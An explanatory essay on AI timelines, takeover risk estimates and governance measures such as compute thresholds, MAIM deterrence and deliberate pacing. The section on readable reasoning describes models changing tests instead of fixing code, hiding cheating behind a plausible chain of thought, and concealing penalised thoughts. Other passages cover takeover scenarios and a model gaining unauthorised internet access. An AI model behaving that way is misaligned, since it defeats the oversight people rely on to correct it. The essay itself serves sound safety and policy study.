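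Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. He warns that in a self-reinforcing process, a small change in the acceleration can shift the date substantially. He also thinks that people who had followed the companies' own statements should have changed their minds months earlier, and that some are now overreacting.

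### Superintelligence

Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be well beyond Hendrycks's AGI but short of superintelligence.

Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development did not slow. He had in mind systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little hope of competing with or controlling them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was influenced by METR's findings and by hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had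 produced in about a month.

Ege Erdil, one of the critics who called stories of AI doom unfalsifiable, expects slower progress, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. But when he debated Kokotajlo in late November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either probability justified serious planning. Comparing only their central dates, 2027 for Kokotajlo and 2040 for Erdil, would hide how much probability Erdil assigns to the next two years.

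### Takeover and extinction

Estimates of catastrophe differ in the event and the period as well as in the probability.

| Speaker and date | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, March 2025 | A catastrophe or another extremely bad outcome | None given | About 50% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
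| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Three years | About 50% |

Christiano gave the three-year figure in Toronto at the Hinton Lectures, where he opened by saying there was a "high risk" of a takeover. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined this as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require that. The takeover also doesn't have to be permanent, although he expects recovery would be hard. His figures are therefore close to estimates of existential risk, but not quite the same. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he gave the estimates as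 a private citizen.

His two figures are consistent. A 50% risk over three years, spread evenly, is about 21% a year, because 0.79³ ≈ 0.5. His figure for the next year is lower, at about 10%, because it allows for the chance that developers take precautions that slow them down. He told Patel that the risk over that year would be significantly more than 10% if they didn't.

The figures also imply how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time, then a 10% risk of takeover means that about 30% of the cases with superintelligence end in takeover. His actual figure must be higher, because the one-in-three chance assumes no slowdown and the 10% does not. Much of the disagreement about the coming year is about how soon superintelligence will arrive, since somebody who accepted the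 30% but gave superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving within the year would put the risk of takeover at 1.5%.

The estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction came from Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic. It is easy to attribute to Jacob Coxon because Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* put the estimate and Coxon's resignation in the same headline. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on pre-training there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over, but his statement gave no probability.

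Amodei's warning that month was about a different event. He said that agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Allowing six to 18 months for what they predicted would happen within six would have produced a good forecast.

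This is a reason to take short timelines seriously even when they come from people who sell AI. Some of the leaders' boldest predictions are still hard to judge. Khoja and Hiscott quote Amodei's 2024 prediction of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026, and his colleague Jack Clark's expectation that AI would be cleverer than Nobel laureates in many fields by late 2026 or 2027. Models have produced proofs that would establish any mathematician's career, but they could not do an employee's work at Epoch AI to the expected standard.

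A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is also weak evidence that someone can forecast takeover or extinction. Forecasters learn from being wrong, and nobody has had the chance to do that with predictions of this kind. The probabilities are useful mainly for showing what a person believes and which premise they doubt.

### What reasoning models did to the dates

Forecasts of AGI changed little when reasoning models arrived, although Hendrycks thought reasoning had greatly sped up AI progress. After OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the forecast for "strong AGI" on the prediction site Metaculus came forward by about a year, to mid-2031. It had ranged between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so a one-year change was within its normal range. A similar forecast on another site, Manifold, moved from 2030 to 2029. Forecasters may have already expected such an advance, because researchers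 had been prompting models to work in steps since 2022.

Ord argued that relying on inference scaling lengthens timelines, because the extra cost recurs with every use. A model might then match a person at some job long before it was cheap enough to replace that person.

By the earlier estimates, the jump was equal to nine months to a year of progress, while a 30-fold price increase takes about 16 months to disappear at the average rate of decline. On those figures, reasoning would bring forward the first model that could do a given task, but not the first to do it at the old price, so Ord and Hendrycks could both be right about different dates.

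Whether reasoning caused a single jump or also a faster trend matters much more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI was 60 points away on Epoch's capabilities index when o1-preview appeared:

- At the old rate of 6 points a year, AGI would take ten years.
- With a single jump of 6 points and the same rate afterwards, it would take nine.
- With the jump and a new rate of 14 points a year, it would take 54 ÷ 14, or a little under four.

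The small shift in Metaculus forecasts is about as large as a single jump would justify. The faster trend since then would justify a much larger shift, but nobody has established how much of that trend is due to reasoning. The evidence therefore supports an estimate that reasoning alone brought AGI forward by about a year.

### Multiplying the five premises

The probabilities in the next table are invented. They refer to the next ten years, and each assumes that the premises above it are true.

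| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps happen | 95% | 95% |
| Few jumps remain before AGI | 70% | 67% |
| AGI automates AI research | 80% | 53% |
| People lose control of the loop | 40% | 21% |
| The loss is permanent | 50% | 11% |

Making the first premise certain would raise the result only from 10.6% to 11.2%. Changing the fourth premise can have a much larger effect. In the earlier example of a recursion with 20 generations, safeguards that held 95% of the time in each generation had a 64% chance of failing at some point, and safeguards that held 99.9% of the time had a 2% chance. Replacing the 40% with those two figures gives a final result of 17% or 0.5%, more than a 30-fold difference. Two people who agree about everything else, including the date of AGI, could still disagree this much because they differ on how reliable safeguards are.

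For the five premises alone to produce Hendrycks's 50%, they would need an average probability of about 87% each, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5. He doesn't have to believe the premises are that likely, because his estimate isn't limited to this one route.

Multiplying the probabilities like this gives the probability of one route to the outcome, which is easily mistaken for the probability of the outcome itself. Even if the second premise is false and AGI still requires several breakthroughs, AI might automate research, because doing so does not require an AI that understands rhythm or remembers what happened last week. If this happens in half of the cases in which the first three premises don't all hold, the chance of automated research rises from 53% to 53% + 0.5 × 47%, or about 77%, and the final result rises from 11% to 15%.

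Other routes to existential catastrophe, such as growing dependence on AI or a permanent dictatorship, need no automated research. If they had a 5% chance of causing one in the cases where the loop did not, the total would be 15% + 0.05 × 85%, or about 20%. That is almost twice the original product, although every number in the table is unchanged.

It is also unreliable to estimate the probability of each route separately and add up the results. One catastrophe could involve two routes, for example if a recursion produced the agent that later escaped, and a simple sum would count it twice. The probabilities are not independent either, because a fierce race between states would make all the routes more likely, and better safeguards might make several less likely.

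Long chains can mislead in the other direction when people forget to estimate each premise's probability as if the earlier premises were true. Someone might give the fourth premise 5% because they doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to escape control. But under the third premise, AI can already do all of AI research, so part of that doubt belongs earlier in the chain. If they also gave the third premise a low probability, they have counted the same doubt twice. Splitting the argument into more steps would create more chances to make this mistake.

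## Whether such jumps can be managed

Whether people lose control after a jump depends partly on how much time they have to respond. Slow adoption, the way reasoning models work, regulation, deterrence between states and a deliberate slowdown could each give them time. OpenAI's o1 was a fairly easy case because the company released an early version that anyone could test. An unexpected algorithm would be harder to manage if one company discovered it, ran it on chips it already had, and used it in its own research before telling anyone.

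### Slow adoption

A new ability changes little until people put it to use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't defend every such delay, and they ask what stops researchers from testing more drugs in computer simulations. They also want society to become more resilient to AI's risks, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence.

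Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so a normal technology can still have enormous effects. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

Hendrycks replies that "normal technology" describes today's AI but may stop describing it within a few years. Earlier technologies took effect only after people reorganised their work, whereas a sufficiently general AI could do much of the reorganising. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with colleagues, leaves open whether AI would remove obstacles such as the legal requirements for building factories. It considers one future in which such obstacles remain strong and people with abilities that AI lacks earn most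 of the gains, and another in which AI removes the obstacles and most of the gains go to the owners of data centres.

This disagreement matters most for growing dependence on AI, since companies and armies have to adopt AI before they can depend on it. It matters less for an escaped agent, which doesn't need anyone to adopt it, and for AI research, where the company that builds a model is also its first user. A company that discovered an unexpected algorithm might build several generations of models before hospitals or banks had adopted the first.

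Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a jump inside a company and plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) recommends preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. So even people who expect slow adoption want a separate safeguard against such a jump.

### Readable reasoning

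Overseers can inspect a reasoning model's written steps. A second model can read all of them and alert a person if, for example, a coding agent writes that it will change the tests instead of fixing the program. This works best on hard problems, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has to reveal at least part of its plan there. It may be able to carry out a simple plan without writing anything down.

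A readable chain of thought can still mislead, because training with verifiable rewards checks the final answer, not whether the chain shows how the model reached it. For example, a model could copy the answer from a stray file and then write out a sound derivation, and someone reading the chain would see no sign of the copying.

Chains of thought may also become harder to read as developers improve their models. Training a model to reason in fewer tokens saves money, but it may lead the model to use a shorthand that people can't follow. Penalising suspicious thoughts, as described earlier, may only hide them.

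Developers may eventually have a reason to build models that don't reason in words. When a model chooses a token from 100,000 possibilities, it passes at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits of information from the end of one run to the start of the next. If the network's internal state at that point consists of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, passing on the whole state would carry up to 64,000 bits, though much of that might be useless. A developer who learned to use the extra information could get a more capable model whose reasoning nobody could read.

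An unexpected algorithm could therefore both bring a jump in ability and remove the readable steps. A company could refuse to use such an algorithm, but it would risk falling behind any rival that found the same method. Readable reasoning is a useful safeguard for models that work like o1, but developers would have to choose to preserve it in later models.

### High running costs

Models that need a lot of inference compute can't spread as quickly, because the same chips run fewer copies of them. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if the first human-level systems cost more than human workers, governments could see demonstrations and researchers could study the systems before the technology transformed the economy. Thieves would also gain less from stealing a model, because they would still have to pay to run it.

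High costs don't protect against someone who needs a dangerous ability only a few times. A group trying to make a biological weapon might want only a handful of very good answers and be willing to pay heavily for each. Ord notes that extra inference compute would also let more models, including weaker ones, become capable enough to give such answers. Within a few years, falling prices would remove most of the protection that high costs do offer.

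A developer can afford expensive inference too, and AI research may be what it is most willing to spend on. A new algorithm might also make models cheaper to run, in which case cost would not slow the jump even temporarily.

### Rules based on training compute

Regulators can't easily measure how dangerous a model is, so some laws use its training compute as a substitute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that used at least 10²⁵ operations in training. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ together with a test of the company's revenue. The Biden administration also used 10²⁶ in an executive order that President Trump later revoked. These thresholds let regulators concentrate on a few leading models and leave the rest alone.

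Ord argues that inference scaling weakens such rules in ways that depend on where companies use the extra compute. If they use it in deployment, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. His earlier exchange rate gives nearly the same exponent, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. But he also reports that each tenfold increase in inference can be worth anywhere from three to ten times as much pre-training. Four such increases would then be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much, so the model could match one trained with anywhere from just under California's threshold to 100 times that threshold.

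These gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten, and a model trained with more compute can use extra inference too, so Ord doesn't want regulators to abandon training-compute thresholds. Regulators could test models with large inference budgets, or set a lower threshold for models trained to reason. The EU can designate a model as high-risk because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute, but California's law does not allow this.

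If companies use the extra compute inside the lab, outsiders may not know that a jump has happened. Ord describes a method called iterated distillation and amplification:

1. The developer gives a model extra inference compute so that it performs better than usual.
2. The developer trains a new model to match that performance without the extra compute.
3. The developer repeats both steps with the new model.

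DeepMind used this method to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its network started with no knowledge of the game. The program used the network to search many moves ahead, trained it to predict the results of the search, and then searched again with the improved network. Within 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the older version. Even without searching, the final network played at a professional level.

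If this worked for language models, a developer could turn slow, expensive reasoning into quick answers. The new model would lack the high running cost and the written steps that make a reasoning model easier to manage. Ord said in 2025 that nobody had yet seen a company succeed at this, and that the process might level off early or need ever larger models. But a company that succeeded could keep the result secret. Inference compute used during training counts towards the European threshold, but the duties apply only once the company places the model on the European market. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

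A simpler problem is that a model can advance the frontier without reaching the regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish thinks would affect the company more than most other developers.

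*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls the figures very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such plan would publish new algorithms openly, on the assumption that inspectors are watching every data centre large enough to exploit them. A commenter points out in reply that "most" still allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

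A line at 10²⁵ would cover more models, but it would go out of date. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimated, then after about 20 months developers will need only a tenth as much compute for the same result. A jump could have the same effect at once. Epoch AI's central estimate was that reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Another advance of that size would let a model just under the new line match one just under the old line.

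Rules that apply to the company and cover its unreleased models would deal better with an unexpected algorithm. Kaplan's charts suggest why such rules are necessary. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. The company also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This access might reveal a hidden jump, provided the evaluators can tell the public about it. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could say whether its conclusions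 depended on redacted evidence, but it could not publish that evidence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks has proposed deterrence between states, which he, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reason as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could overpower its rivals. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger them as well.
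2. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, and they would not trust a promise to use the AI peacefully.
3. They have the means to stop it, because training a leading model requires large data centres that are hard to hide or defend.
4. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, so it does not make one.

Moving a data centre underground would not protect its builder from rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues say an underground centre would take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something unrelated to AI.

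Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were designing the next generation of AI without people, but not if AI were only assisting human researchers. MAIM therefore limits how far a country can remove people from AI research, but does not directly limit how capable a model may be.

States would respond to a dangerous project in stages:

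| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' workplace messages and getting into their personal devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

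Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these stages to one another in advance so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, which would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. An AI might carry out the inspection and report only whether the site complied, without revealing any code.

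Critics doubt that rivals could detect a dangerous project in time. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, notes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that MAIM assumes states can monitor progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections.

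It is also hard to tell when a rival has crossed the line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear red line. AI research is automated gradually. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision has risen from 1% to 26%, and it isn't obvious what percentage should prompt a rival to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

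That example is weaker than it looks, because outsiders can see a blackout but not who is doing a company's research. METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the company's cooperation, and was still uncertain why progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency might learn more by stealing records, or it might misread them.

A mistake of that kind could start a conflict. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues warn that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed stages would reduce it. They are right that the danger would exist anyway, but they also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage, which could make a mistaken attack more likely.

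Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, giving up is worth zero, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the attempt. Trying has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10, minus 0.9 times any further loss from failure, so the threat deters the state only if that further loss exceeds about 11.

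Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and that its rivals could respond more severely at each stage. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence, because it would slow a bid for dominance and expose the state's intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is a more modest claim than saying that no state would attempt such a bid.

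MAIM would work less well against an unexpected algorithm. Its threat of sabotage works because leading AI has depended on large, fragile hardware, whereas a new method might consist of a few files and what several researchers know. Bombing a data centre would delay the use of the method but not destroy it. Espionage could spread the algorithm, since an agency that discovered it could give it to its own country's developers. The threat would regain some force if the company then tried to run a million automated researchers, because they would need a great many chips.

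### Deliberate pacing

In 2026 people inside the leading companies began calling for a slowdown. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

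The waiting period would slow research most when research was moving fastest. If each generation of models takes a year, a three-month wait lengthens the cycle to 15 months and cuts the pace by a fifth. If automation has shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait lengthens it to four months and cuts the pace by three-quarters. The rule would also cover a model built with an unexpected algorithm, because it depends on how strong the model is, not how the company made it. A company might still avoid the rule by taking many steps, each too small to count as "much stronger". A national law would not slow developers in other countries, so a foreign rival might use some of the time gained to advance.

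In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, company leaders Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argue that something far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if perfectly aligned. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

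Such limits require a way to measure capability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, which here is ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

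Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but warns that it measures only the result of pre-training, not reinforcement learning. He also thinks companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The history of reasoning models supports his view. OpenAI probably built o1-preview on a base similar to GPT-4o's, so the pre-training loss would have changed little, but o1-preview gained about a year's worth of progress on Epoch AI's index. A limit on perplexity alone could have missed the jump on which Hendrycks bases his argument, so Pachocki's proposal would need the other measurements it allows for.

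A slowdown could instead restrict how companies use their compute. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), research on making models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. Much of the rest goes to serving customers. Each company would log its computing jobs so that auditors could check the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

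That would be good enough to confirm a broad slowdown. It would not reliably catch an algorithm that needs little compute, since according to Ord, the extra training for one early reasoning model added only about 1% to the cost of its base model. The company might not need to cheat, because it could look for the algorithm with the 20% it was still allowed to use. But with less compute for experiments, it would probably find fewer such algorithms.

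OpenAI has shown that a company can pause training on its own for a short time. According to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pause is evidence that companies sometimes stop despite commercial pressure, but it lasted 11 days and followed an incident that OpenAI noticed. An unexpected algorithm might cause no incident, and a company could see a better test score as a reason to continue.

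The White House has obtained wider, voluntary commitments. Companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. An auditor inside a company is more likely to notice a new algorithm than a regulator who counts training compute, but only if the standards cover unreleased models and give the auditor someone to report it to.

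### Hendrycks on moratoria and prohibition

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a voluntary moratorium in 2025. Its supporters hoped the great powers would stop when tests showed that AI could hack or operate autonomously, but armed forces want those abilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that states would break even a treaty unless they faced a threat of force.

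In October 2025, however, Hendrycks signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

The two positions are compatible if states enforce the prohibition. A month before the statement, Hendrycks and Khoja had written that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and deny violations. They argued that deterrence could lead to such an agreement, because fear of sabotage would give states a reason to allow inspections. On this view, MAIM is a means of pressuring states to adopt the prohibition and keep to it.

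Hendrycks also seems to have become more willing to stop development, so enforcement does not explain everything. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares policies with low, medium and high control, lists pausing AI under high control, and recommends the medium option. By November 2026 Hendrycks was calling for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. That would remove one source of rapid progress, but companies could still look for better algorithms with smaller runs. Anthropic's figures also suggest that a run need not be among the biggest to advance the frontier.
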